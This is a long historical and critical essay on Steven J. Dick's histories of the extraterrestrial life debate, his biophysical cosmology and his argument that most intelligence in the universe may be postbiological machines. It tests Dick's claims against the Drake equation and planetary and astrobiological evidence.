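# Steven J. Dick's cosmic evolution framework and the step to a postbiological universe

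## Dick's three histories of the debate over life on other worlds

In 2003 the American astronomer and historian of science Steven J. Dick argued that most of the intelligence in the universe may be artificial. He reasoned that wherever intelligent life survives long enough, its culture will eventually change much faster than its biology, and machine minds will probably replace biological ones. He called the result a postbiological universe.

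Dick came to this claim after some thirty years of work on an older question, whether there is life beyond Earth. He took a degree in astrophysics at Indiana University in 1971 and a doctorate there in the history and philosophy of science in 1977. The U.S. House of Representatives' biography *Steven J. Dick* (2013) lists 24 years at the US Naval Observatory, three of them on a mountaintop in New Zealand, and then a term as NASA's chief historian from 2003 to 2009. At the Observatory he measured the positions of stars and wrote history in his spare time, until it made him its historian in 1987. While working there he published three histories of the extraterrestrial life debate, all with Cambridge University Press: *Plurality of Worlds* (1982), *The Biological Universe* (1996) and *Life on Other Worlds* (1998).

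### SETI and the Drake equation

The newest part of that debate is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, in which astronomers listen, mostly with radio telescopes, for signals that nature would not produce. In 1961 the American astronomer Frank Drake needed an agenda for a small meeting on the subject at Green Bank, West Virginia. He broke one unanswerable question, how many civilizations in our galaxy could be signalling now, into seven smaller ones:

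N = R* × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

| Factor | Meaning | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| R* | new stars formed in the galaxy each year | astronomical |
| fp | fraction of those stars with planets | astronomical |
| ne | planets fit for life in each such system | astronomical |
| fl | fraction of those planets on which life begins | biological |
| fi | fraction of living planets on which intelligence evolves | biological |
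| fc | fraction of intelligent species that build technology we could detect | cultural |
| L | years for which such a civilization lasts | cultural |

The product of the first six factors is the number of new signalling civilizations per year. Multiplying that rate by L gives the number that exist at any one time, just as the number of people in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times their average stay.

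Suppose that ten stars form each year, that half of them have planets, and that each of these systems has two planets fit for life. Suppose also that each of the steps to life, intelligence and technology succeeds one time in ten. The first six factors then multiply to 10 × 0.5 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one new civilization per century. If L, the lifetime of a civilization, is 1,000 years, N is 10. If L is a million years, N is 10,000. These inputs are invented, but N is proportional to L whatever the other factors are.

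Drake regarded his equation only as an aid to discussion. Others took it more seriously and updated the factors as data came in. Better telescopes can improve estimates of the astronomical factors, but they can't show how long civilizations last unless a search succeeds. This last factor depends on what intelligent beings do to themselves and their surroundings over long periods, which makes it a question about culture. Dick's 2003 argument starts from this factor.

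### *Plurality of Worlds* (1982)

When Dick proposed the history of the debate as a dissertation, Vic Thoren, Indiana's historian of astronomy and the obvious adviser, turned him down. Thoren objected that the subject was not science and had no history worth writing about. Edward Grant, a medievalist in the same department, knew that medieval scholars had argued at length over the "plurality of worlds", the older name for the belief in other inhabited worlds, and took Dick on. Dick told this story to Jon Phillips (2020) in *Steven Dick*, an oral history interview for the American Institute of Physics. The dissertation became *Plurality of Worlds*, which runs from Democritus in the fifth century BC to Kant in the eighteenth century AD.

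Dick answered Thoren that each major position on other worlds depended on a cosmology, a theory of how the universe as a whole is built. The Greek atomists held that the universe consists of atoms moving through an endless void. They reasoned that if a finite number of atoms had made our world, an infinite supply should make infinitely many worlds. Michael Crowe (1997), in *A History of the Extraterrestrial Life Debate*, warns against taking these worlds for planets. An atomist "world" was a whole cosmos with an earth at its centre, and we could probably never see the others.

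Aristotle's physics ruled out other worlds. He held that earthy matter naturally moves towards the centre of the cosmos and fire moves away from it. A second cosmos would have a second centre, so its earth would have to fall towards both that centre and ours. Medieval scholars inherited this argument, and Albertus Magnus and Thomas Aquinas both rejected other worlds. In 1277 the bishop of Paris condemned a list of propositions that seemed to limit God's power, including the claim that God could not make many worlds. Over the next century Jean Buridan, Nicole Oresme and William of Ockham found flaws in Aristotle's case, though all three still concluded that there was only one world.

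Copernicus's book of 1543 changed the meaning of "world" to a body one could see in the night sky. He never mentioned life elsewhere in print, but if the Earth was a planet, any other planet might be like it. As early as 1550, the Lutheran reformer Philip Melanchthon was warning readers not to imagine that Christ had died and risen on other worlds too.

Descartes thought that matter filled all space and turned in whirlpools, or vortices, each with a star at its centre, which suggested that every star had planets. In 1647 he wrote that he neither inferred that intelligent creatures existed elsewhere nor saw any proof against them. Bernard de Fontenelle was less cautious, and his popular dialogues of 1686 described a Cartesian universe full of inhabitants. The book went through dozens of editions.

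Newton is a harder case, because his law of gravity doesn't imply that any world is inhabited. Dick found the connection in natural theology, the practice of reasoning from nature to God. Newton's planets kept moving without divine help, but God could still show his greatness by populating them. By Crowe's count, most leading Enlightenment thinkers had joined the debate by the eighteenth century, the great majority in favour of other worlds, and Kant took up the subject in nine of his books.

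Crowe, a historian at Notre Dame, was working on the next period while Dick finished this one, and the two corresponded. Crowe's volume, covering Kant's day to the early twentieth century, came out in 1986. It and Dick's book on the twentieth century completed what the two men call the Cambridge trilogy.

### *The Biological Universe* (1996)

*The Biological Universe* (Dick, 1996) continues the history from Percival Lowell and the canals of Mars, then covers the search for planets, the origin of life, UFOs, science fiction and SETI in about 600 pages. It describes belief in extraterrestrial intelligence as a worldview in its own right, a "biophysical cosmology". The "Limits of Science" in its subtitle are practical ones. Scientists repeatedly worked with instruments that were barely good enough for the question, and had to decide how much they could conclude from marginal results.

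The Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli reported straight lines on Mars in 1877, and Lowell, an American with his own observatory, argued that they were the irrigation works of a dying civilization. Many other astronomers said they saw the lines too, but they were drawing detail at the limit of what their telescopes could show. The argument lasted until about 1915, by which time most astronomers had concluded that the canals did not exist.

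In 1963 Peter van de Kamp announced a planet around Barnard's star, one of the Sun's nearest neighbours. A planet too faint to see should still pull its star slightly from side to side, and van de Kamp had looked for that wobble on photographs taken over several decades. The shift he reported was about a micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) on the plates, and it proved spurious. Dick was well placed to judge the episode because his own work involved measuring tiny shifts in the positions of stars. Astronomers finally found a planet around a Sun-like star in 1995, when they measured changes in the speed of the star 51 Pegasi along the line of sight, which varies by 59 metres per second either way every 4.2 days. They inferred this planet too, without seeing it, and the method gives only a minimum for its mass because a heavier body on a tilted orbit would produce the same signal.

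The two Viking landers tested Martian soil directly in 1976, but the result was still ambiguous. Engineers had to decide what sign of life to look for, and they chose metabolism, so the landers added nutrients to the soil and checked whether it gave off gas. One experiment gave a positive result, and Gilbert Levin, who ran it, maintained that he had found life. Most of his colleagues disagreed, mainly because another instrument found no organic molecules in the soil. The matter looked settled when Dick wrote, but in 2008 the Phoenix lander found perchlorates on Mars. These salts can destroy organic molecules when heated, and Viking had heated its samples. The discovery weakens the main argument against Levin's claim, though it does not show that he found life.

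### *Life on Other Worlds* (1998)

Dick told Phillips that he shortened the book because foreign publishers would not translate 600 pages. The shorter version, which was translated into five languages, has about 290 pages and omits the full references. Dick calls it an "abridgement and update" in *Publications by theme*, a list on his website. In *Life on Other Worlds*, a review of the shorter version, Danny Yee (2004) judged that its annotated guide to further reading would serve most people better than full references. Yee found the writing dry in places and the coverage wide.

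The update mattered because *The Biological Universe* appeared in May 1996, and later that year a NASA team announced possible fossils of microbes in a meteorite from Mars. The team had four lines of evidence: tiny worm-like shapes, globules of carbonate, grains of magnetite, and a family of organic molecules. It conceded that each had a non-biological explanation but argued that finding all four close together pointed to life. Critics replied that weak clues do not become strong by being close together, and most specialists now side with the critics. The scientists could not agree even with the rock in the laboratory, so the trouble Dick had described with telescope observations did not come from distance alone.

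Reviewers liked the books. Dick reprints extracts from reviews on the *Books* page of his website. Joseph Tatarewicz, in *Science*, praised the documentation of *The Biological Universe*, and Karl Hufbauer, in *Isis*, welcomed it as the completion of the trilogy. Crowe commended *Life on Other Worlds* for its accuracy and balance. Dick chose these extracts himself, but Times Higher Education's *The changing face of ET* (1998) also called the 1996 book scholarly. Most of this praise is for the books' coverage and leaves open whether Dick was right about what kind of history he was writing.

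### Lovejoy's rival reading

All three books depend on the claim that the extraterrestrial life debate belongs to the history of science. Thoren was not the only one to doubt this. In 1964 the evolutionary biologist George Gaylord Simpson mocked exobiology, as the study of life beyond Earth was then called, as a science that had yet to show that its subject matter existed. Dick later replied that physicists had searched for gravitational waves before anyone had shown that they existed, and nobody denied that this was physics. The comparison is limited, because physicists had a theory that predicted the waves and their behavior, while no theory yet predicts how often life begins.

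A more serious challenge came from within the history of ideas. In *The Great Chain of Being*, the American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy (1936) had traced the belief in other worlds to what he called the principle of plenitude, the idea that a perfect and inexhaustible creator would leave no genuine possibility unrealized. On this view, which did not depend on telescopic evidence, God has unlimited power to create and life is possible wherever there is matter, so there was no evident reason why any part of the universe should lack inhabitants.

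Lovejoy had good arguments. He thought the move from "the Earth is a planet" to "the planets have people" was a loose analogy that would persuade only those already inclined to agree. Some had reached the same conclusion without Copernicus's theory. In 1440 the future cardinal Nicholas of Cusa proposed that the Moon and the Sun were inhabited. Before the nineteenth century there was no scientific evidence for inhabited planets, or even for stars scattered through space at different distances, since nobody measured the distance to a star until 1838.

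Dick published an early version of his case in 1980 in the *Journal of the History of Ideas*, which Lovejoy had founded. His best evidence comes from the Middle Ages. Lovejoy says that the premises of plenitude were current throughout the period, even among theologians who refused to draw the conclusion. Those premises therefore cannot explain by themselves why the belief spread in the seventeenth century and not in the fourteenth. Buridan, Oresme and Ockham had a bishop's ruling that God could make other worlds, but still decided that he had not. Cosmology changed between the two centuries. The shift from Descartes's physics to Newton's fits Lovejoy's account better. If belief in other worlds followed from physics, the collapse of Descartes's vortices should have shaken it, but Crowe finds that it made little difference.

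Other historians interpret this history differently. The literary historian Karl Guthke, in *Nightmare and Utopia*, agrees with Dick about the period after Copernicus. He calls the belief in life on other worlds a defensible extrapolation from facts, and gives much of the credit to Galileo, whose telescope showed mountains on the Moon and moons around Jupiter. But Guthke departs from Dick on the earlier period, counting the atomists' worlds as philosophy and the medieval ones as theology. Crowe relies on Dick's research for the medieval material but does not adopt his emphasis. He treats the dispute over Lovejoy as unresolved, and says that ideas like plenitude dominated the thinking of Giordano Bruno, the most enthusiastic pluralist of the sixteenth century. He also calls the scientific evidence behind Fontenelle's claims slim.

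Probably plenitude gave people a reason to want other worlds, and their cosmology determined whether there was room for them. Dick has since moved some way towards this view, writing that science and philosophy are inseparable in the debate. That claim is weaker than the one he needed against Thoren, but it is enough to keep the subject within the history of science, where cosmologies have always included some philosophy.

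## Biophysical cosmology and cosmic evolution

Dick's first book traced beliefs about other worlds to the cosmologies of the people who held them. By the end of the 1980s he was making the stronger claim that, in the twentieth century, belief in a universe full of life had itself become a cosmology. He published "The Concept of Extraterrestrial Intelligence: An Emerging Cosmology" in 1989. A 1991 conference paper described a passage "From the Physical World to the Biological Universe", and he named a 1997 conference paper "The Biophysical Cosmology", after the new view. He reprinted both conference papers in his 2020 collection, *Space, Time, and Aliens*.

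### What the claim adds to physical cosmology

Physical cosmology can describe the size, age, structure and history of the universe without mentioning life. Biophysical cosmology adds that such a universe ordinarily produces life. In his 2000 essay *Many Worlds*, on the website Metanexus, Dick treats the term as another name for "the biological universe" and lists its three central assumptions: planetary systems are common, life originates wherever conditions are favourable, and evolution culminates in intelligence. Some who hold the view also expect alien technology to be compatible enough with ours for communication, probably by radio. None of this requires aliens to look or think like us.

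Dick calls this a worldview, meaning something larger than a hypothesis. He expects it to affect religion, philosophy and much else, as the ideas of Copernicus and Darwin did. But he also holds that it "seeks confirmation no less than physical views of the universe". These two ambitions are in tension, because people can keep a worldview for many reasons besides the evidence.

The assumptions must be confirmed separately, through searches for planets, experiments on the origin of life, and studies of how intelligence evolves. The most useful discovery would be life that began independently of life on Earth. Rocks travel from Mars to Earth, as the famous meteorite did, and microbes might survive the trip. If Martian microbes shared our DNA and biochemistry, they might be our distant relatives, and finding them would not show how often life begins.

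### The comparison with Copernicus

Dick's abstract for an invited talk to the American Astronomical Society in January 2003, *Astrobiology and the Biological Universe* (Dick, 2002), presents astronomers with a choice between two universes. In a physical universe, cosmic evolution commonly ends in planets, stars and galaxies. In a biological universe, it routinely continues to life, mind and intelligence. He illustrated the first with Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels, in which humans have a galaxy to themselves, and the second with the work of Arthur C. Clarke. Astronomers had faced a similar choice four hundred years earlier, between an Earth-centred and a Sun-centred system. In a later lecture, *Cosmic Evolution*, Dick compared the present situation to Galileo's when he wrote his *Dialogue* on the two systems in 1632. He expects astrobiology, the study of life in the universe, to decide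 between the physical and biological universes.

Dick chose Copernicus partly because of the consequences of the Copernican theory. In *The Extraterrestrial Life Debate* (Dick, 2000), a lecture in Washington, he contrasted two times astronomers moved humanity from the centre. The Copernican theory led to a new physics and a bitter theological quarrel. When astronomers in the early twentieth century found that the Sun lies far from the middle of the galaxy, there was no such quarrel, because no church or government had anything at stake. Dick thinks the discovery of extraterrestrial intelligence would follow the Copernican pattern.

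The comparison works less well for the evidence. Galileo and his opponents disagreed about a single solar system that both could observe. In 1610 he saw Venus go through a full set of phases, which could not happen in Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. Dick's physical and biological universes differ in how often life arises across billions of planets, and the true frequency could lie anywhere between almost never and almost always. Dick's two options leave out the frequencies in between. Galileo also simplified his choice by giving little attention to Tycho Brahe's system, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth, although it explained the phases of Venus equally well.

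### The weak biological universe

Dick pointed to the missing case in the Washington lecture. A "weak" biological universe has abundant microbes and other simple organisms, while a "strong" one has many centres of intelligent life.

The history of the Earth makes the weak version plausible. Life appeared here about 3.8 billion years ago, and for some two billion years it consisted only of bacteria and similar cells. Cells with nuclei came next, and many-celled life proliferated about a billion years later. If other planets develop at this pace, or stop partway, then most living worlds hold only microbes. In the Metanexus essay Dick conceded that this record "might argue for a universe full of bacteria", but he also gave the optimists' answer, that a universe more than twelve billion years old has had time to produce intelligence much older than ours. He leaned towards the optimists and called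 the biological universe "the probable truth we now face", though he allowed that the abundance of intelligence was open to argument.

A universe full of bacteria fits neither of the definitions Dick gave the astronomers, because it has too much life to be a physical universe but too little intelligence to be a biological one. It would confirm the first two assumptions of biophysical cosmology and refute the third. This matters for Dick's later work because a postbiological universe can only develop from intelligent species. Finding simple life would still be important. In "Cultural Aspects of Astrobiology", Dick recalls that the 1996 claim of Martian fossils led the US vice president to convene a meeting of experts on its implications for society. He adds that nobody had seriously studied the cultural effects of finding primitive life.

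### Cosmic evolution as an idea

Both of Dick's universes result from the same process, cosmic evolution. In his chapter *Cosmic Evolution*, in Dick and Lupisella's *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), he defines it as the connected evolution of planets, stars, galaxies and life, and extends it to intelligence and culture. The connection is essential because each stage supplies the next: stars make heavy elements, planets form from them, and living things use them. Astronomers of the early twentieth century studied how planets, stars and galaxies change, but mostly as separate subjects.

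Biophysical cosmology is therefore a claim about how far the process of cosmic evolution usually gets. A scientist can accept that the process occurs and still reject this claim. The French biologist Jacques Monod thought that life had arisen from ordinary chemistry by luck, and compared our existence to a winning number at Monte Carlo. Simpson helped build the modern theory of evolution but gave exobiology little chance of success.

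Dick finds parts of the idea of cosmic evolution throughout the nineteenth century. Pierre-Simon Laplace's nebular hypothesis held that the solar system had condensed from a rotating cloud. The British writer Robert Chambers applied evolution to other worlds, and Darwin explained how species change on Earth. Herbert Spencer extended evolution to society but not to extraterrestrials. His American follower John Fiske extended it to extraterrestrials in the 1870s, in *Outlines of Cosmic Philosophy*. Popular astronomers brought the idea to a wide public. Richard Proctor, in England, held that every planet would eventually have life. Camille Flammarion, in France, thought that life began spontaneously and evolved by natural selection wherever it could, and that humans were in no sense its highest form.

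Professional astronomers had almost no way to test these ideas. Spectroscopy, the analysis of light into its colours, showed that the stars contain the same elements as the Earth. As late as 1920 the American astronomer W. W. Campbell, an opponent of Lowell's Martian canals, argued that life might be universal because the same materials and laws are found throughout the universe. That argument establishes that life elsewhere is possible, but not how common it is. Lowell kept to physical evolution in *Evolution of Worlds* (1909) and did not extend his claims about a Martian civilization to the rest of the universe.

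Biologists were no more enthusiastic. Alfred Russel Wallace, who had discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, concluded in 1903 that humanity's place in the universe was probably unique. He believed the universe was only 3,600 light years across, with us near its centre. He multiplied the physical, cosmic and evolutionary improbabilities and put the odds against an equal of man on any other planet at a hundred million million to one. The individual factors were guesses, so the size of the result does not make it more credible, a problem the Drake equation shares.

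Ten years later Lawrence Henderson, a biological chemist at Harvard, argued that the properties of matter are closely suited to living things. Water, for example, stores a great deal of heat and so steadies the temperature of oceans and bodies. Henderson concluded that cosmic and organic evolution are one process and that biologists could call the universe "biocentric". Dick credits him with the essence of a great idea, which then lay dormant for almost half a century. But Henderson's chemistry supports only part of Dick's case, because matter may be very well suited to life and still rarely produce it if the first step is hard enough.

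### From 100 planetary systems to a billion

Dick thinks Henderson's idea lapsed partly because scientists came to believe that planets were rare. A few years after Henderson wrote, the British astronomer James Jeans persuaded most scientists that planets form when two stars pass so close that one pulls material out of the other. Stars are so far apart that this almost never happens. On Jeans's theory, cosmic evolution would nearly always stop at stars, and novelists such as Olaf Stapledon took up the larger story.

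Opinion then reversed quickly. By Dick's account, the accepted number of planetary systems in the galaxy rose from 100 in 1943 to one billion in 1958. In 1943 Kaj Strand and others reported what looked like planets around a few nearby stars, and Henry Norris Russell, the most respected American astronomer of the day, welcomed the reports in an article called "Anthropocentrism's Demise". Astronomers also revived the nebular hypothesis, in which planets are a normal by-product of star formation. The statistics of double stars supported it, as did the slow rotation of stars like the Sun, which suggested that planets had taken up the missing angular momentum.

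Nobody had yet confirmed a planet outside the solar system, and Dick calls the new figure premature and optimistic. The figure rested mostly on theory, but later observation showed that it was much closer to the truth than the old one. This is the best historical reason to trust the biophysical cosmologists, though it concerns only the first of their three assumptions.

The second gained experimental support in the same years. In 1924 the Russian biochemist Aleksandr Oparin proposed that life had developed in stages from simple chemicals on the early Earth, and J. B. S. Haldane independently reached a similar theory in Britain. Stanley Miller and Harold Urey tested part of it in 1953. Miller passed electric sparks through a mixture of water vapour, methane, ammonia and hydrogen, meant to resemble the early atmosphere, and obtained amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. The following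 year the Harvard biochemist George Wald declared that life would inevitably arise on any planet similar to Earth in size and temperature. His claim went well beyond Miller's result, since the early atmosphere may have had a different composition and there are many steps between amino acids and a cell that can reproduce.

In 1959 the physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison showed that existing radio telescopes could detect signals from other stars, and Drake began listening in 1960. Dick says that all the elements of the modern debate, including the cultural one, were in place once Drake wrote his equation in 1961.

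### NASA's programme

NASA provided most of the money that turned these ideas into a research programme. In 1955 the astronomer Otto Struve considered the word "astrobiology" but decided it was too early for a new discipline. Five years later the biologist Joshua Lederberg coined "exobiology" and published a practical agenda for it, based on spaceflight. By 1976 NASA had spent $100 million on the Viking biology experiments. It kept exobiology going through the 1980s with about $10 million a year in grants, and spent some $55 million on SETI before Congress ended that programme in 1993. The agency began its astrobiology programme in 1996, and direct funding had reached $50 million by the time of Dick's 2003 talk.

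In 1986, NASA's Ames Research Center also produced a picture of cosmic evolution that runs from the birth of stars through RNA and DNA to intelligence, technology and astronomers. The agency's 1997 plan for its Origins programme described a similar chain of events but ended with "the profusion of life", leaving out intelligence and technology. Dick attributes the omission to the vote in Congress, after which NASA could no longer use public money to support work on extraterrestrial intelligence.

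The growth of the field is therefore poor evidence that its central claim is true. In *Extraterrestrial Life as the Great Analogy* (Sullivan, 2013), the astronomer Woodruff Sullivan lists NASA's patronage and the wish to find another Earth among the possible biases of modern astrobiology.

### Whether the claim can be tested

Simpson's 1964 attack was partly about this money. He called exobiology "a gamble at the most adverse odds in history" and asked that one-tenth of what the space programme was staking go to the classification and evolution of organisms on Earth, his own field. The next year Asimov, though friendly to exobiology himself, gave the objection its slogan in the title of an article, "A Science in Search of a Subject".

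Dick argued that other sciences also search before they find, citing the Higgs boson, planets around other stars and gravitational waves. Physicists and astronomers have now found all three. He added that astrobiologists use the same empirical methods as geologists and astronomers. This is a good answer to the charge that exobiology was not science, but it leaves open what would count as failure. Nineteenth-century astronomers were doing science when they looked for Vulcan, a planet they thought was disturbing Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist. Astronomers could give it up because the theory specified where it should be, and because Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it.

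Biophysical cosmology does not predict where life will be found, so a failed search rules out only the places and signals it covered. But Dick claims that life is common, not merely that it exists somewhere, and repeated failures can count against that claim. Suppose that astronomers could examine 100 planets with favourable conditions and would detect life on any that had it. If life begins on a fraction f of such planets, the chance that all 100 are lifeless is (1 − f)^100, which falls below 5 per cent once f is greater than about 3 per cent. After 100 failures, it would be very hard to maintain that life originates wherever conditions are favourable.

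Such a test works only if astronomers decide in advance which conditions are favourable. Sullivan's chapter describes how the astronomer William Herschel argued in 1795 that the Moon was inhabited because it resembled the Earth in having mountains, seasons, and day and night. He knew that it had no seas, no rain and, as far as he could tell, no air, and he concluded that its inhabitants had adapted. He used the same reasoning to argue that the Sun was inhabited. Herschel was the best observer of his age, but no observation could have changed his mind while he was free to assume that the inhabitants were suited to whatever conditions he found. Modern astrobiologists who move the search underground whenever they find no life on a surface may be right to do so, but they are also adjusting their assumptions to fit what they find.

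Theories in physical cosmology have faced harder tests than Dick's two universes. In the 1950s Fred Hoyle's steady-state theory, in which the universe has no beginning and always looks much the same, was a serious rival to the Big Bang. In 1965 radio astronomers found a faint glow of microwaves across the whole sky, which the Big Bang theory had predicted and the steady-state theory had not. Most cosmologists soon abandoned Hoyle's view. Dick's two universes have no comparable test, because he defines them with words like "commonly" and "routinely" and gives no numbers. Finding one independent origin of life on a nearby world would nearly settle the matter in favour of the weak version, but evidence against it could only accumulate slowly.

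The strong version, in which the universe is crowded with ancient intelligence, is more open to objection. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that if technological civilizations existed, some would have had ample time to cross the galaxy and reach us, and none has. His argument doesn't count against a universe in which life elsewhere is only bacterial. It also depends on what very old societies would want to do, which nobody knows.

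Dick has been more confident than the evidence warrants. In the Washington lecture he said there was still no scientific evidence for a biological universe. By 2014, according to the Library of Congress' *Astrobiology Chair Steven Dick Discusses Research, Tenure at the Library*, he considered the discovery of life a matter of "when, not if". Someone who holds that view will take every failed search to mean "not yet". Dick does accept that his worldview could in principle be rejected, since he counts rejection among the possible fates of any worldview. His biophysical cosmology is best understood as three testable assumptions with a general outlook built on them, and the evidence supports some of the assumptions much better than others.

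The first is now secure, because NASA's count of confirmed planets around other stars passed 6,000 in September 2025 and surveys imply that the galaxy has at least as many planets as stars.

The second remains open. In April 2025 a Cambridge team led by Nikku Madhusudhan reported signs of dimethyl sulfide, or a closely related gas, in the atmosphere of the planet K2-18b. On Earth marine microbes make most of this gas, but other groups reanalysed the data and found no convincing trace of it. That September NASA scientists described minerals in a Martian mudstone that microbes often produce on Earth, but that ordinary chemistry may also be able to produce. The rover's sample of the rock is still on Mars, so the laboratories that might settle the question can't test it. Dick takes the early start of life on Earth as a possible clue that microbes arise easily, but it is weaker evidence than it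 seems. Intelligence took nearly four billion years to appear here. If it usually takes about that long, only planets where life began early will have intelligent observers, however rare life may be. David Spiegel and Edwin Turner gave this argument a mathematical form in 2012.

The Earth is still the only evidence for judging the third assumption, and evolutionary biologists disagree about what its history implies. Stephen Jay Gould studied the fossils of the Burgess Shale, which preserve some of the earliest animals, and concluded that if evolution ran again from there, anything like human intelligence would almost certainly not appear. Simon Conway Morris, who worked on the same fossils, noticed how often separate lineages evolve the same adaptations, and thinks that intelligence would evolve again given the right conditions. But he doubts that those conditions are common, and he subtitled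 his book on the subject *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*.

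## The argument from a biological to a postbiological universe

Biophysical cosmologists hold that evolution commonly leads to intelligence. For most of his career, Dick's account ended with that step, but in 2003 he asked what would happen to intelligent species over the thousands or billions of years that followed.

### From interstellar humans to machines

Dick had not yet reached the idea of machine successors in *Cosmic Humanity* (Dick, 2000), also published as "Interstellar Humanity". He began with Olaf Stapledon, the British philosopher and novelist, who in 1948 had imagined people settling the solar system and breeding new human races to suit its planets. Dick extended the forecast to the stars and the year 3000. He expected radio contact with other civilizations, then interstellar travel by people who might have altered their own genes for the journey. He mentioned robotic intelligence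 only as one of several coming technologies that would "change only the details, not the fact, of interstellar humanity". He was still choosing between a physical and a biological universe.

By April 2002 those details had become Dick's main subject. He gave the keynote paper at a SETI conference in Trenton, New Jersey, and Allen Tough, a futurist at the University of Toronto, replied in *Post-biological Implications for SETI*. Tough (2002) found the idea reasonable and thought it "quite likely, or at least quite possible" that our galaxy is postbiological. He added that machine intelligence need not arise in many places, because one or two long-lived civilizations could gradually spread it through a galaxy.

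"Cultural Evolution, the Postbiological Universe and SETI", a journal paper published in June 2003, gave the full argument (Dick, 2003). Dick and Lupisella reprinted it in their 2009 NASA volume under the title *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*. Dick complained that SETI scientists often call extraterrestrials older and wiser than us but imagine them with technology like ours. He understood why, since astronomers can search only with the instruments they have. He proposed "Stapledonian thinking", which means considering how biology and culture would change over the 14 billion years that astronomers study. Historians think in thousands of years and geologists in billions, but almost nobody outside science fiction had considered culture on the longer scale.

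Dick credits earlier writers with connecting aliens and machines. In 1966 Roger MacGowan and Frederick Ordway argued that any society that builds highly intelligent automata must expect them to dominate it, unless it keeps them much less intelligent than itself and also destroys them or wipes their memories at regular intervals. Carl Sagan and Iosif Shklovskii published a much more popular book on extraterrestrial life that year, which overshadowed MacGowan and Ordway's. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec used the word "postbiological" for a future Earth on which our "artificial progeny" have displaced us. The physicist Paul Davies and the SETI astronomer Seth Shostak raised the possibility of machine aliens in the 1990s. In *Fermi's Paradox* (Ćirković, 2009), the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković traces postbiological evolution back further, calling it a "Haldanian" idea because J. B. S.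 Haldane was already treating physical, chemical, biological and cultural evolution as continuous in the 1920s. In *The Postbiological Universe* (Dick, 2006), a short restatement for a space congress, Dick said that earlier writers had not grounded the idea in cultural evolution.

Dick defines a postbiological universe as one in which most intelligence is artificial, though it may still contain microbes, animals and people. He argues for it from three premises: the oldest civilizations could be several billion years old, technological civilizations last more than 100 years and probably much longer, and cultural evolution eventually overtakes biological evolution and produces something far beyond biological intelligence.

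### How old the oldest civilizations could be

Dick starts from the age of the universe, 13.7 billion years. Sun-like stars and rocky planets could have formed within about the first billion years. If intelligence takes another five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it took on Earth, it could have appeared somewhere 7.5 billion years ago. For our own galaxy, he estimates four to five billion years ago. Mario Livio based his estimate on when stars produced carbon fastest, and concluded that the first civilizations emerged about 3.7 billion years ago. Nikolai Kardashev estimated that they are six to eight billion years old.

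Dick concludes that the maximum age of a civilization lies between 1.7 and 8 billion years, but the lower figure is the Australian astronomer Ray Norris's estimate of the median age. In *How Old is ET?* (2000), Norris assumed that Sun-like stars have formed steadily for ten billion years, that each produces a civilization after five billion, and that the civilization dies with its star five billion years later. On those assumptions, civilizations' ages should be spread evenly between zero and five billion years. The median should therefore be 2.5 billion, although Norris gives 1.7 billion. Neither error undermines Dick's argument, which would still hold if the ages were off by a billion years.

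Later work on planets supports Dick's argument. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Choices* (2026) discusses Charles Lineweaver's finding that the median age of terrestrial planets is about 6.4 billion years, nearly two billion years more than Earth's. Other civilizations could therefore have had a long head start, but the finding does not show that any did.

Norris also noted that, by the estimates of the time, supernovae and gamma-ray bursts should destroy nearly all life on a planet every 200 million years, yet life on Earth has lasted about four billion. Either the estimates were wrong, or the Earth has been so lucky that we are probably alone in the galaxy. Dick prefers the first explanation and cites a later study that found milder effects from gamma-ray bursts. The survival of life on Earth doesn't by itself show which explanation is right, because the inhabitants of a very lucky planet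 would see the same record.

### How long civilizations last

A civilization that arose billions of years ago may have lasted only a few centuries. Our own, the only technological civilization we know of, shows that L, the lifetime in the Drake equation, can be at least 100 years. Dick argues that L is probably much longer. Individual societies have often collapsed, but human civilization as a whole has lasted five millennia, and he thinks part of it would survive even a nuclear war. Cosmic impacts large enough to bring down civilization occur roughly every 300,000 years, and those that would probably kill our species occur tens of millions of years apart. A civilization that had settled in space might survive these too. The philosopher John Leslie was less optimistic about the near future and gave humanity a 70 per cent chance of surviving the next five centuries.

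Dick measures a civilization's lifetime from its invention of electronic computers, which on Earth came at almost the same time as radio technology. If civilizations last less than 100 years, they remain biological. Between 100 and 1,000 years, he expects a mixture of cyborgs and genetically engineered people. Beyond 1,000 years, he says, a civilization will "almost certainly" have become postbiological, so his argument does not require lifetimes of millions of years.

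History is a weaker guide to L than both optimists and pessimists suppose. Kathryn Denning (2009), in *Social Evolution*, a survey in the same NASA volume, points out that archaeologists decide where one civilization ends and another begins. People have lived at the Maya city of Lamanai continuously since at least 1000 BC, even though the Maya are famous for collapsing. Denning also objects that discussions of L usually assume technology develops along a single path, so that a society with radio is expected to invent weapons of mass destruction as well. Technology on Earth has developed in a much less orderly way. Her objection weakens pessimistic forecasts of L, but it applies equally to Dick's assumption that computers lead to machine successors on a schedule.

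A statistical calculation by the astronomer David Kipping and his co-authors, reported by Universe Today, suggests a much younger civilization than Norris's estimate does. They assumed that short-lived civilizations are common and long-lived ones increasingly rare, and found that a civilization we detect would on average be about twice as old as ours. That would put it some 12,000 years ahead of us and well past Dick's threshold if our civilization is 12,000 years old, but only about a century ahead and probably still part biological if ours began with radio.

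### Whether culture replaces biology with machines

According to Dick, the human brain's capacity has not changed for 100,000 years, while culture has changed enormously and at an increasing pace. To predict where culture is going, he proposes the Intelligence Principle. According to this principle, cultures evolve mainly through the effort to preserve knowledge and intelligence, increase them and pass them on, and "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved".

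Dick defends the principle by pointing to competition. Individuals and societies seek better education, information and technology because these bring advantages, and greater intelligence helped our species outcompete other hominids. A society that could raise its intelligence but chose not to would be taking a risk. Genetic engineering might help, but only within the limits of the human brain, so he expects artificial intelligence to matter most.

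The account of cultural evolution is the weakest part of the argument, and Dick admits many of its problems. He reviews attempts to explain culture in Darwinian terms, including the theory that genes and culture evolve together and the theory that ideas replicate as genes do. None has become widely accepted. He says that even a good theory might not predict our own future, much less that of extraterrestrials. He therefore extrapolates from current trends, and the Intelligence Principle is a postulate about which trend will prevail.

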